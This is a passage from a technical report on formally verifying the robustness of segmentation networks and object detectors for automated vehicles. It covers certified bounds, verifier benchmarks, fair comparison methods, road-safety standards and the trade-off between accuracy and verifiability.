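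Massena and colleagues computed the worst-case IoU for the "person" class on Cityscapes. An attacker can lower it by making the network miss person pixels or label other pixels as "person". Their program tries each way of dividing the attacker's budget between these two errors and, for each error, picks the pixels whose labels need the least perturbation to change.

| ε | Lowest possible IoU for people |
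|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.075 | 6.49% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

At the radius where 81.80% of all pixels are certified to stay correct, the guaranteed lower limit on the IoU for people is only 3.83%. Even on unchanged images, the IoU for people is below 50%. The true worst case may be much better than the lower limit, but an engineer can't rely on that without a tighter proof.

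The same weakness appears in medical images. On 256 by 256 endoscope images, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that a change of 0.1 would hide at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels. For a change of 0.2, the limit rose to 76.8%.

Weighting the loss more heavily for small objects, as suggested earlier, or using a lower temperature for pedestrians might widen these margins, but nobody seems to have tested either for this purpose.

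### Why the bound loosens as ε grows

The certificate allows every change in the scores with an ℓ2 norm of up to Lε, including changes that no image in the perturbation set can cause. For example, it allows an attacker to choose the pixels whose predictions are easiest to change, anywhere in the image, and change each one's scores in the worst direction. In a real network, neighbouring pixels share features, so their scores can't change this freely. A larger budget allows more of these impossible combinations.

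Massena and colleagues measured the gap between the certificate and accuracy under attack by attacking each of 500 pet photographs with three methods and keeping the worst result. The gap was small at small radii but widened as the radius ε grew. Part of it may exist because the attacks can miss the worst image. The network also matters, because a larger radius requires larger margins, and training for those lowers clean accuracy.

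Using receptive fields can tighten the bound, because a change in one part of the image can't affect distant labels. Massena and colleagues cite a smoothing method that exploits this locality, but it took 1,204 seconds per image.

The bound is also loose because L must hold for every possible image, while the network's output may change less near the image being certified. For classifiers, Lee and colleagues addressed this by combining the Lipschitz limit with interval bounds. They pass a ball and a box through the network together, and the true features must lie in both. On average, this reduced the worst-case change in the scores by 25% to 55%. It takes more computation than a plain Lipschitz certificate, but far less than branch and bound. A segmentation network could use the same combination, although nobody appears to have tried it.

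### Detectors with Lipschitz limits

A literature search found two attempts to build detectors from Lipschitz layers, and neither provides a certificate. According to *LipSSD*, in 2020 Becktor and colleagues built a detector for two classes of objects at sea and tested it against noise and blur. *LipSSD* constrains the backbone and the class scores of an SSD detector but leaves the part that predicts box offsets unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can learn regression. The paper also tests a scaled version with a larger Lipschitz constant.

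The table gives mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on clean images and under attacks on the class and box losses. KITTI contains road scenes, LARD contains runways, and Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs.

| Dataset and attack ε | Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, 1.0 | Ordinary SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 27.5% |
| | Scaled Lipschitz SSD | 80.0% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
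| | Lipschitz SSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| LARD, 1.0 | Ordinary SSD | 95.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| | Scaled Lipschitz SSD | 95.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% |
| | Lipschitz SSD | 94.8% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | Ordinary SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| | Scaled Lipschitz SSD | 65.1% | 7.4% | 16.4% |
| | Lipschitz SSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% |

On road scenes, the Lipschitz detector lost 3 points of clean precision and kept most of its performance under attack. The attack radius was ten times the smaller radius that Massena and colleagues certified for images of the same size. On everyday photographs with 20 classes, the detector lost 22 points of clean precision, perhaps partly because a network with orthogonal layers cannot start from standard pretrained weights. Training also took about twice as long.

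The results under attack do not prove that the network is robust, but a certificate may be possible. The convolutions that predict the offsets also have a finite Lipschitz constant, which could be calculated and multiplied by the backbone's constant. The product would limit how far each offset can move, and the exact IoU methods described earlier could turn those limits into a guaranteed overlap. If the product were too large, the offset layers would need their own constraint, which would lower accuracy by an unknown amount.

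## Checking the result and measuring the trade

After changing a detector's layers or training it against a worst-case loss, an engineer needs to know how much this reduced accuracy and how many more proofs it made possible. The engineer has to train a second network for comparison and test both in the same way, because published figures were measured with other networks, datasets, verifiers and time limits.

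### A controlled comparison

The second network, or baseline, is the one the engineer would have built without verification in mind. It can use max pooling, attention, a wide receptive field and pretrained weights. The comparison then has six steps:

1. Split the data by drive or location, so that near-identical frames don't end up in both the training and the test set. Keep part of the training data aside for tuning.
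2. Train both networks on the same images at the same resolution, spend equal effort on tuning them, and repeat each final training run with several random seeds.
3. Choose the property, the perturbation set and a random sample of test cases before looking at any results.
4. Attack each network on every case that it gets right on the original image.
5. Run the same verifier on the cases that survive, with the same hardware and time limit.
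6. Report clean accuracy, attack accuracy (the share of cases that are right and survive the attack), certified accuracy, timeouts and time per query for both networks.

A third network, with the new layers but ordinary training, shows how much of the accuracy loss comes from the layers and how much from the training. If the verifiable network needs smaller images than the vehicle would otherwise use, the engineer should also test a baseline at full resolution, because shrinking the images also reduces accuracy.

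All the accuracy figures must measure the same thing. Mean average precision penalizes false boxes, while certified accuracy for a detector usually counts objects, so the difference between them is meaningless. For a detector, clean accuracy should be the share of objects it finds on the original images, at the same confidence threshold and minimum IoU as in the proof. Mean average precision should be reported separately. For segmentation, pixel accuracy should be compared with certified pixel accuracy, and mean IoU with certified IoU.

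### What each gap means

Suppose an engineer tests two detectors on 1,000 objects, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Baseline | Verifiable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the original image | 80 | 160 |
| Broken by the attack | 420 | 140 |
| Counterexample found only by the verifier | 20 | 10 |
| Proved | 90 | 640 |
| Timeout | 390 | 50 |

The verifiable detector has lower clean accuracy than the baseline (84% versus 92%), but higher accuracy under attack (70% versus 50%) and higher certified accuracy (64% versus 9%).

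The gap between clean and attack accuracy measures fragility, because the attack makes the detector fail on those objects. This gap is 42 points for the baseline and 14 for the verifiable detector. The gap between attack and certified accuracy is 41 points for the baseline and 6 for the verifiable detector. It consists of objects that the attack did not break but the verifier could not certify, either because a counterexample exists that the attack missed or because the verifier timed out. Some of the objects that timed out may be robust.

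The true robust accuracy lies between the share of objects proved robust and that share plus the timeouts, which is 9% to 48% for the baseline and 64% to 69% for the verifiable detector. Certified accuracy rose by 55 points, but robust accuracy may have risen by as little as 16. In that case, the other 39 points come from objects on which the baseline was already robust but the verifier timed out.

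When verification often times out, it can be impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust until a verifier settles more of those cases. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 classifiers that had the same kind of certified training, one with twice as many channels per layer as the other. At an ε of 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of images for the narrower network and 60.28% for the wider one. But it timed out on 6.58% of images for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one, so their true robust accuracies could be as high as 72.62% and 74.61%, respectively.

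Provability can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Kaulen and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. This makes the proofs harder but leaves clean accuracy and true robustness unchanged.

### How the verifier affects the comparison

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* gives an example of how a fast verifier can mislead. The paper retrained four published CIFAR-10 classifiers at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound.

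| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 68.76% | 50.09% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 64.06% | 46.29% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 57.82% | 53.97% |
| IBP | 67.35% | 57.50% | 53.21% |

CROWN certified more images for the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, than for MTL-IBP and SABR, but the ranking reverses with branch and bound, a stronger verifier. The original MTL-IBP and SABR networks had reached 63.24% and 62.84% with branch and bound. No verifier could certify more than about 58% of images for the two older methods here, because the attack had already broken the rest.

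The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then bound propagation without branching. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 and 1,982. SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks, which explains some of the difference, but it fell much further behind on proofs than on counterexamples.

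The trade-off also includes verification time per query. Among the classifiers that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, complete verification took an average of 7 seconds per test image for IBP and 47 seconds for MTL-IBP. Means are hard to interpret when many cases time out. With a limit of 1,000 seconds and 14.33% timeouts, the timeouts alone add 143 seconds to the mean, and a longer limit would add more. Plotting how many cases the verifier settles within a given time avoids this problem. The competition reports call this a cactus plot.

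Verifiers also make mistakes. A 2025 benchmark included 50 cases with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT and CORA wrongly reported proofs for 12 and 18 of these cases, respectively. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark. An engineer should run a few similar cases through the chosen verifier and repeat a sample of its proofs with a second one.

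Counterexamples also need checking, because rounding differs between computers. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues replayed each counterexample in a fixed software environment. The altered image had to lie exactly within the perturbation set. If the image violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the verifier still received points, but the counterexample could not count against another verifier's proof. For a vehicle, it is natural to replay counterexamples in the software that will run the network on the road.

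### How the choice of test cases distorts the result

Many studies verify only images that the network gets right. This hides the loss of clean accuracy and can make the less useful network look better. After retuning, one IBP classifier had 69.18% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, and one SABR classifier had 81.96% and 64.11%. The verifier proved 81% of the correctly classified images for IBP and 78% for SABR, but SABR is 8 points ahead when all images are counted. The runway proof rates of Brückner and colleagues also cover only images that the network gets right, so they are not certified accuracies.

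Competition benchmarks often leave out easy cases to challenge the verifiers. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, that had 54.57% clean accuracy and 40.42% accuracy under attack. CROWN could certify 29.08% of the images. The benchmark used only images that survived the attack but that CROWN could not certify, about 11% of the test set. A verifier that proved 50% of these cases would raise certified accuracy on the full test set to only about 35%.

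The two classifiers with different widths belong to a similar benchmark in the 2026 competition. For each of six networks, the benchmark's designer chose ten cases, including three that had timed out in an earlier run. Cases that timed out in that run therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with only 5% of the run's 60,000 cases.

Small samples add random error. For a proof rate p measured on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

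1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a proof rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±14 percentage points for 50 cases, ±4.4 for 500 and ±1 for 10,000. Objects in one frame, or frames from one drive, are not independent, so the real margin for a detector is wider.

Testing both networks on the same cases reduces the sampling error in the difference between their proof rates. Suppose that, out of 500 objects, the verifier proves 30 only for the first detector and 10 only for the second. The first detector's proof rate is 4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If each detector were tested on a separate sample of 500 objects, with proof rates near 50%, the margin of error would be about 6 points, and the same lead could be due to chance.

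### What fair tuning changed

A new method can look good because the baseline was not tuned. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues that research on certified training has this problem. Most papers report only one network per method, usually tuned by hand to compare well with earlier results. But each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison based on one network per method depends on the balance each researcher chose between the two.

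The researchers instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that were beaten on one measure only by networks that did worse on the other. They used Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next settings to try using a statistical model of the results so far. It varied the learning rate, the warm-up length, the ε used in training, the weight of each loss and several other settings together. Each method was allowed 300 training runs per task.

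To save time, they scored each run with fast verifiers and used α,β-CROWN only on the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for some of these classifiers, next to the earlier figures from *CTBENCH*.

| Task | Method | *CTBENCH* | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
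| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in clean accuracy shrank from 11.2 points to 3.5. Most of the newer method's apparent advantage had come from better tuning. On TinyImageNet, SABR gained about 10 points of clean accuracy and 8 of certified accuracy.

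The ranking changed as well. On TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and the two oldest, plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, were the best choice when clean accuracy mattered more. The differences at 8/255 were small, which suggests that certified training has made little progress at larger perturbations since 2018.

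The retuned MTL-IBP also certified more TinyImageNet images (30.67%) than the 2026 distillation methods described earlier (about 28%). The study did not retune those methods, and doing so might improve them too.

These scores are still too high, because the researchers followed the common practice of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. If the networks then trained on only the other four fifths, some of that drop comes from having less data. The researchers also trained each network only once during the search, so some networks may be on the front because of a lucky run. The standard deviation across repeated runs was up to 0.5 points.

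In the MTL-IBP search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took 237 hours and complete verification took 1,311 hours, using one high-end GPU at a time. Cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced verification to 208 hours and still identified nearly all the same networks as best. Cutting the number of training runs did more harm. A short limit therefore makes sense when tuning a detector, and a long one for the final report.

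Fast verifiers are a riskier shortcut. On average, their ranking of the best networks agreed fairly well with the complete verifier's (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but for the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. An engineer who can't do 300 runs could start from good settings and vary only the weight of the interval loss. In a test with 20 values of this weight, this came close to matching the full search.

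### A segmentation benchmark with tiny images

The competition has included a few perception networks closer to those in a vehicle. In 2022, engineers at the carmaker Chongqing Changan contributed two small U-Nets that segment 31-by-47-pixel photographs of cars from the Carvana dataset. Müller and colleagues describe the first as four convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalization and a ReLU. The second adds average pooling and a transposed convolution. The verifier had 300 seconds for each case.

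The property requires more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels to keep their original label when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 or 3/255. The original labels come from the network's own mask, so the benchmark measures stability, not accuracy. Up to 142 pixels may change, so the property can hold even if a whole object of 10 by 14 pixels is lost.

The selection of images makes the task easier still. The test set has one photograph of each of 318 cars, and the training set included the other photographs of the same cars. The designers then drew the cases from the images each network did best on. Only 52 images qualified for the first network, with about 98.8% of pixels correct, and 44 for the second, with about 99%. Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not predict how many ordinary street scenes a verifier could prove.

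Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition scored a segmentation network, so the competition offers no recent measure of progress on them.

### Results for the YOLO benchmarks

The reduced YOLOv2 described earlier gives a clearer picture. Its designers combined adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty, so it is not an ordinary detector, but they did not use certified training. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for its 72 cases in 2025:

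| Verifier | Proofs reported | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 0 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 32 |

NNV's 71 results may not all be proofs, because the tool has a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the competition report doesn't specify where the team used it. On another benchmark, with 200 CIFAR-100 cases, NNV reported 190 proofs while α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so their answers conflicted on at least 19 cases. When the organizers allowed a rounding tolerance of 0.000001, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. The 61 proofs from α,β-CROWN, or 85%, are therefore a safer estimate than NNV's 71 of what formal verification achieved.

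This is a good result for a perturbation set in which thousands of colour values can change. Tiny images, a small backbone and a property that leaves out the final filter made it possible. The published description of the property also sets no minimum IoU and does not rule out false boxes. In 2026 the benchmark moved into the main track, where its 72 cases had a combined time limit of six hours, an average of five minutes each.

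A second YOLO benchmark, based on the traffic-sign dataset CCTSDB, produced very different results. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each settled all 39 cases, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for the other 28. The low number of proofs therefore reflects a fragile network rather than a weak verifier. The network has about 100,000 parameters and keeps its max-pooling layers. Only two input values can vary, which lets a verifier divide the input range directly. It is unclear what these values represent, because the organizers had received no description of the benchmark.

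Collins Aerospace supplied a larger network with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million inputs, as many as a 640 by 640 colour image. The competition report doesn't state the network's task. Both verifiers found counterexamples in all six cases. A counterexample is a single input that violates the property, so finding one is no evidence that proofs would be feasible at this size.

These benchmarks cannot be used to measure how training for verification affects a detector, because they include no ordinarily trained version of the same network and their descriptions do not report clean detection accuracy. For image classification, the 2022 competition included two networks with the same architecture, adversarially trained at different strengths. A similar pair of small YOLO networks, one with ordinary training and one with certified training, would let researchers use every competing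 verifier to measure the tradeoff between accuracy and verifiability in a detector.

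## Deciding whether the accuracy loss is acceptable in a vehicle

A detector that misses more pedestrians in ordinary driving adds risk to every trip, while a robustness proof helps only when the camera image is altered in a way the proof covers. A safety engineer has to weigh the added risk against this benefit and justify the choice to an assessor. The road standards describe what that justification must contain but leave the choice of network to the carmaker.

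### What the road standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when hardware or software malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development methods. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW obtained approval for its first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road. They note that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to fix every error they find. This doesn't suit a perception network, which will always miss some pedestrians.

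ISO 26262 grades methods for ordinary software as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* reproduces these grades. According to AbsInt, which makes code-analysis tools, the standard recommends formal verification of the software architecture at ASIL C and D, but highly recommends control-flow and data-flow analysis at those levels. These methods examine program code, whereas a network's behaviour depends mostly on its trained weights.

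Test coverage, another standard measure in software safety, also works badly for neural networks. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that a network with smooth units has no branches, so a single test achieves full coverage and shows almost nothing. In a ReLU network every unit is a branch, so full coverage is infeasible. They propose formal analysis instead.

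ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a detector works as built but misses a pedestrian in low sun. It calls for engineers to study the scenarios that trigger such failures and to keep monitoring the system after release. For Level 3 and above, it suggests breaking down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for each component. Werling and colleagues find its guidance on how to do this vague.

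The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts the two older standards to AI. In the introduction, ISO explains that it sets no detailed requirements for the process or the product because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Developers must instead build an assurance argument that links each safety claim for their own project to evidence. The document has chapters on deriving requirements, managing data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in operation. According to ISO's records, it reached the stage "to be revised" in February 2026. A project on DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* began in June 2026.

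None of the three appears to require a formal proof for a neural network. BMW also seems to have gained approval without one, since Werling and colleagues describe a case based on statistical validation of the neural sensor channels.

A separate standard for all industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select and apply formal methods. It distinguishes between demonstrating robustness, which statistics can do, and proving it, which takes formal analysis. A carmaker that uses proofs could follow this standard when documenting them.

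### Where a proof fits in a safety argument

Engineers first have to decide which standard governs each part of the system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) assigns the AI model in a learned battery charge estimator to ISO/PAS 8800. In a detector, the trained network would fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional code such as the final box filter could stay under ISO 26262.

The next step is to derive requirements for the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for this, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its input space, and the weaknesses found in operation. The perturbation set used in a proof would belong with the definition of the input space, and certified accuracy could serve as evidence that the network meets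 a robustness requirement.

The proven property may be much weaker than the requirement. Werling and colleagues give the example of a system that must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within 1 metre along the road. Suppose the car calculates distance from the bottom edge of the bounding box, using a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At 50 metres, the pedestrian's feet appear 30 pixels below the horizon, and an error of 0.6 pixels shifts the calculated distance by 1 metre. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at that distance. A box that covers only the upper half of the person still has an IoU of 0.5, but the calculated distance would be 115 metres. A proof of IoU ≥ 0.5 would therefore support the claim that the system detects the pedestrian, but not that it locates the person to within 1 metre.

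The argument also needs evidence for several assumptions:

- The perturbation set matches changes that the real camera produces, such as its range of exposure errors.
- The test images represent the roads, weather and people that the vehicle will meet.
- The network in the car computes the same function as the verified one, even after compression and with different rounding.
- The verifier itself is reliable. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on confidence in development tools.

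A proof covers more than an ordinary test of the same image, but ISO/IEC warns that guarantees around one sample do not extend to other samples. If a verifier succeeds on all of 1,000 representative pedestrian images, whether it would succeed on the next one is still a statistical question. The formula that Werling and colleagues use gives an estimated failure rate of 1/1,002 after 1,000 successes and no failures, whether each success is a proof or an ordinary test.

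Safety cases can combine both kinds of evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) discusses an earlier framework that does this, but criticizes it for focusing on design and not fully covering monitoring on the road.

### A break-even calculation

Let m0 be the share of road users that the usual network misses in ordinary frames, and m1 the share that the verifiable network misses. Let q be the share of frames with a perturbation from the certified set. In those frames, the usual network misses an additional share v and the verifiable network an additional share w. If road users are spread evenly over the frames, the total miss rates are:

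usual network: m0 + qv

verifiable network: m1 + qw

The verifiable network therefore misses fewer road users when

m1 − m0 < q(v − w)

Suppose the usual network misses 1%, the verifiable network misses 4%, and v − w is 50 percentage points. The extra 3 points of ordinary misses are worth accepting only if q exceeds 3/50, or 6%.

Suppose the usual network misses 60% of the road users in perturbed frames (v) and the verifiable network misses 10% (w). If 10% of 10,000 road users appear in perturbed frames, the usual network misses 700 (100 in unperturbed frames and 600 in perturbed ones) and the verifiable network misses 500 (400 and 100). If only 2% do, the usual network misses 220 and the verifiable one 420.

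The next table shows the largest accuracy loss that would break even, in percentage points. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Share of perturbed frames, q | v − w = 5 points | v − w = 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 6% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 20% | 1 | 10 |

If the only concern is an attack that affects one frame in 10,000, almost any loss of accuracy on ordinary frames is too large. Common disturbances, such as changes in exposure, can justify a larger loss, but only if they cause a network trained the usual way to fail.

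The proofs give engineers an upper bound on w. A verifiable network can lose only objects that it detects on the original image but that the verifier did not certify, so w is at most clean accuracy minus certified accuracy. Engineers need to measure v by testing the usual network. They should use real or randomly sampled disturbances unless the threat is a deliberate attacker, because an attack finds nearly the worst image in the set, and an ordinary exposure error is rarely that harmful.

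The condition can be demanding, as the two invented detectors from the previous section show. The baseline's ordinary miss rate was 8% and the verifiable detector's was 16%. In the worst case, perturbation adds at least 44 points to the baseline's miss rate and at most 20 to the verifiable detector's. The verifiable detector is therefore certain to miss less only if q is above 8/24, or 33%, and that assumes the worst possible perturbation in every perturbed frame.

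*Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that compares defences by clean accuracy, certified accuracy and computation, gives a rough idea of realistic losses. It concludes that randomized smoothing can scale to large datasets with a loss of clean accuracy within 12%. If this means 12 percentage points and v − w is again 50 points, q would have to exceed 24%.

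The formula depends on how robust the networks are, not on how much of that robustness a verifier can prove. An adversarially trained network with a lower m1 and the same w would miss fewer road users, even if no verifier could certify it. A proof adds knowledge of w, which matters most when failures are too rare or too well hidden for tests to find.

### What the formula leaves out

Some misses are far more dangerous than others. Werling and colleagues calculate the risk of a scenario by multiplying four quantities:

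injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × chance of failure × chance of collision × chance of injury

One illustrative example assumes that a car blocks part of the lane once every 50 hours, that failing to react always causes a crash, and that a tenth of the crashes are fatal. To stay below one death in a billion hours, the vehicle must fail to react in fewer than one in two million encounters. An engineer can use the same factors to weight the misses in the break-even formula. Ten missed pedestrians directly ahead, each with a 10% chance of injury, count as much as 1,000 missed cars with a 0.1% chance each.

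The formula also treats every frame separately, but a car sees most road users in many frames. Suppose the car fails to react only if the network misses a road user in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, a 4% miss rate causes a failure in about one in 10 million encounters, and a 1% miss rate in one in 10 billion. If the same road user is missed in every frame, as might happen with a person in an unusual costume, the failure rates stay at 4% and 1%. Engineers should therefore count missed encounters rather than missed frames.

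Other sensors can compensate for a weaker camera network. Werling and colleagues describe a system with separate camera, lidar and radar channels that brakes when at least two of them detect an obstacle. With miss rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ and independent failures, the system misses

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

If all three sensors have a 1% miss rate, the system misses 0.030% of obstacles. If the camera's miss rate rises to 4%, the system misses 0.089%. The other sensors reduce the harm from lower camera accuracy and the benefit of robustness by the same factor, so the break-even share stays at 6%.

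The break-even share is lower if the other sensors also perform worse in the perturbed frames, for example because it is raining. If the lidar and radar then miss 10% each instead of 1%, the camera matters much more in those frames and the share drops to about 0.7%, so a narrow guarantee is most useful when the other sensors are least reliable.

The formula also leaves out false detections and the needless braking they cause.

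### Arguments for and against accepting the loss

Researchers disagree about how much a vehicle needs formal guarantees. Müller and colleagues call them essential for certification and confident deployment in safety-critical systems. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems at this stage. They add that a general formal solution seems to contradict the purpose of such systems, which is to learn relationships that nobody can write down. They want safety assurance to rely instead on data collected throughout the system's life.

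BMW's approval is evidence against the claim that certification depends on formal guarantees, at least for driving in traffic jams. Ullrich and colleagues' objection is strongest for entire driving systems and large networks with attention. It is weaker for a narrow property, such as one bounding box staying stable when the brightness changes. Verifiers have already proved this property for small detectors.

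The best reason to accept some accuracy loss is that all cars in a fleet share the same network, so a pattern that hides a pedestrian from one car can do the same in thousands of others. A random test would almost never include such a pattern. Verification also produces counterexamples, which show developers where a network is fragile before it is used on the road.

The accuracy loss is certain and measurable, while the benefit of verification depends on how often the stated perturbations occur. The results for Lipschitz segmentation networks suggest that the loss may also fall on the people the system most needs to protect. A proof about tiny pixel changes does not justify missing a cyclist in clear weather unless those changes cause real accidents.

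The level of automation affects the choice too. With a driver-assistance system, the driver can correct many errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that fails once per 1,000 hours, a rate that field tests could demonstrate. A small accuracy loss may be tolerable in such a system, but a proof is also less necessary. At Level 3 the car must handle most failures itself, so accuracy and a proof both matter more.

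### A verifiable main network

The simplest design uses the verifiable network as the car's main detector. The guarantee then applies directly to the output the car acts on, and the car doesn't need to run a second network. But the accuracy loss affects every frame, and current certified sets are small.

Updates also add work. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so invalidates earlier proofs. Each new version would have to be verified again, although an engineer could automate this like other tests.

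The approach is more practical for networks with few inputs. Cheng and colleagues verified highway motion predictors that take 84 numbers describing the car, its neighbours and the road. They checked whether each network could suggest a fast move to the left when another vehicle is there. Although the networks were trained on the same data, the highest leftward speed each could suggest in that situation ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not all of them met the safety requirement. Measuring ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this. For the largest network, the verifier failed to find the maximum speed but proved in about three hours that it never exceeds 3 metres per second.

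Carmakers have worked on similar problems. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues (2024), including researchers from Audi, verified a network that controls parking. Changan supplied the small segmentation benchmark mentioned earlier. No carmaker appears to have published evidence of a production car whose main detector was trained to be formally verifiable.

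### A verifiable network as a checker

A carmaker can instead keep the accurate network and add a smaller, verifiable one that detects obstacles the main network misses. The car brakes if either network detects something, so the pair never misses more obstacles than the main network alone. For example, if the main network misses 1% of obstacles and the smaller one misses 4%, the pair misses 0.04% if their errors are independent and 1% if the smaller network misses everything that the main network misses.

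This design also preserves the guarantee, because if the checker provably detects a pedestrian under every change in the set, the car will react even if the main network fails completely. Requiring both networks to agree would lose that guarantee. In a two-out-of-three vote, the lidar or the radar must still confirm an obstacle that a certified camera channel detects.

Using a second network as a checker causes more false alarms. If the checker detects a nonexistent obstacle in one frame in 1,000 and runs at 10 frames per second, the car would brake unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Requiring several detections in a row would reduce this, but the proof would then have to cover all of those frames. Both networks also depend on the same lens, so dirt or glare can make both fail at the same time.

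Adding a checker does not automatically lower the integrity level required of the main network. Under ISO 26262, developers can lower the integrity level of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement alone. Werling and colleagues conclude that their neural channels do not qualify, because each one sometimes fails to detect an obstacle, so they develop every channel to the full integrity level.

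Simple monitors are already easier to justify. BMW's design switches to a safe fallback path when at least two sensor channels report a violated safety limit. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents FAME, a monitor that engineers generate from formal specifications to keep the AI's output within a predefined safe range. The paper treats it as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and links it to the monitoring requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. Such a monitor can reject an impossible speed or position, but only another perception system can detect a pedestrian whom the detector missed.

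### A narrower operating domain

A carmaker can also limit where the system drives. BMW's first Level 3 system works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues say that changing the product in this way usually reduces risk more than any other measure.

Lower speeds make detection easier. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 100 metres from 130 km/h. With the camera from the earlier example, a pedestrian is about 66 pixels tall at 26 metres and 17 pixels tall at 100 metres. A small verifiable network might lose little accuracy on the 66-pixel pedestrian, although it would need a receptive field large enough to cover the whole person.

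A narrower domain can also weaken the case for a verifiable network. If the domain excludes the conditions that cause most perturbations, q falls. With v − w at 50 points, reducing q from 8% to 2% lowers the acceptable accuracy loss from 4 points to 1. The risk limit may also become stricter, because BMW's framework requires the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers in the same conditions, and humans may have fewer accidents in an easy domain.

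The customer gets a less useful product. The car must also recognize when it is about to leave the domain, then hand over to the driver or, if the driver does not respond, stop safely. Separate evidence must show that it can do all of this.

### An unrestricted network with statistical evidence

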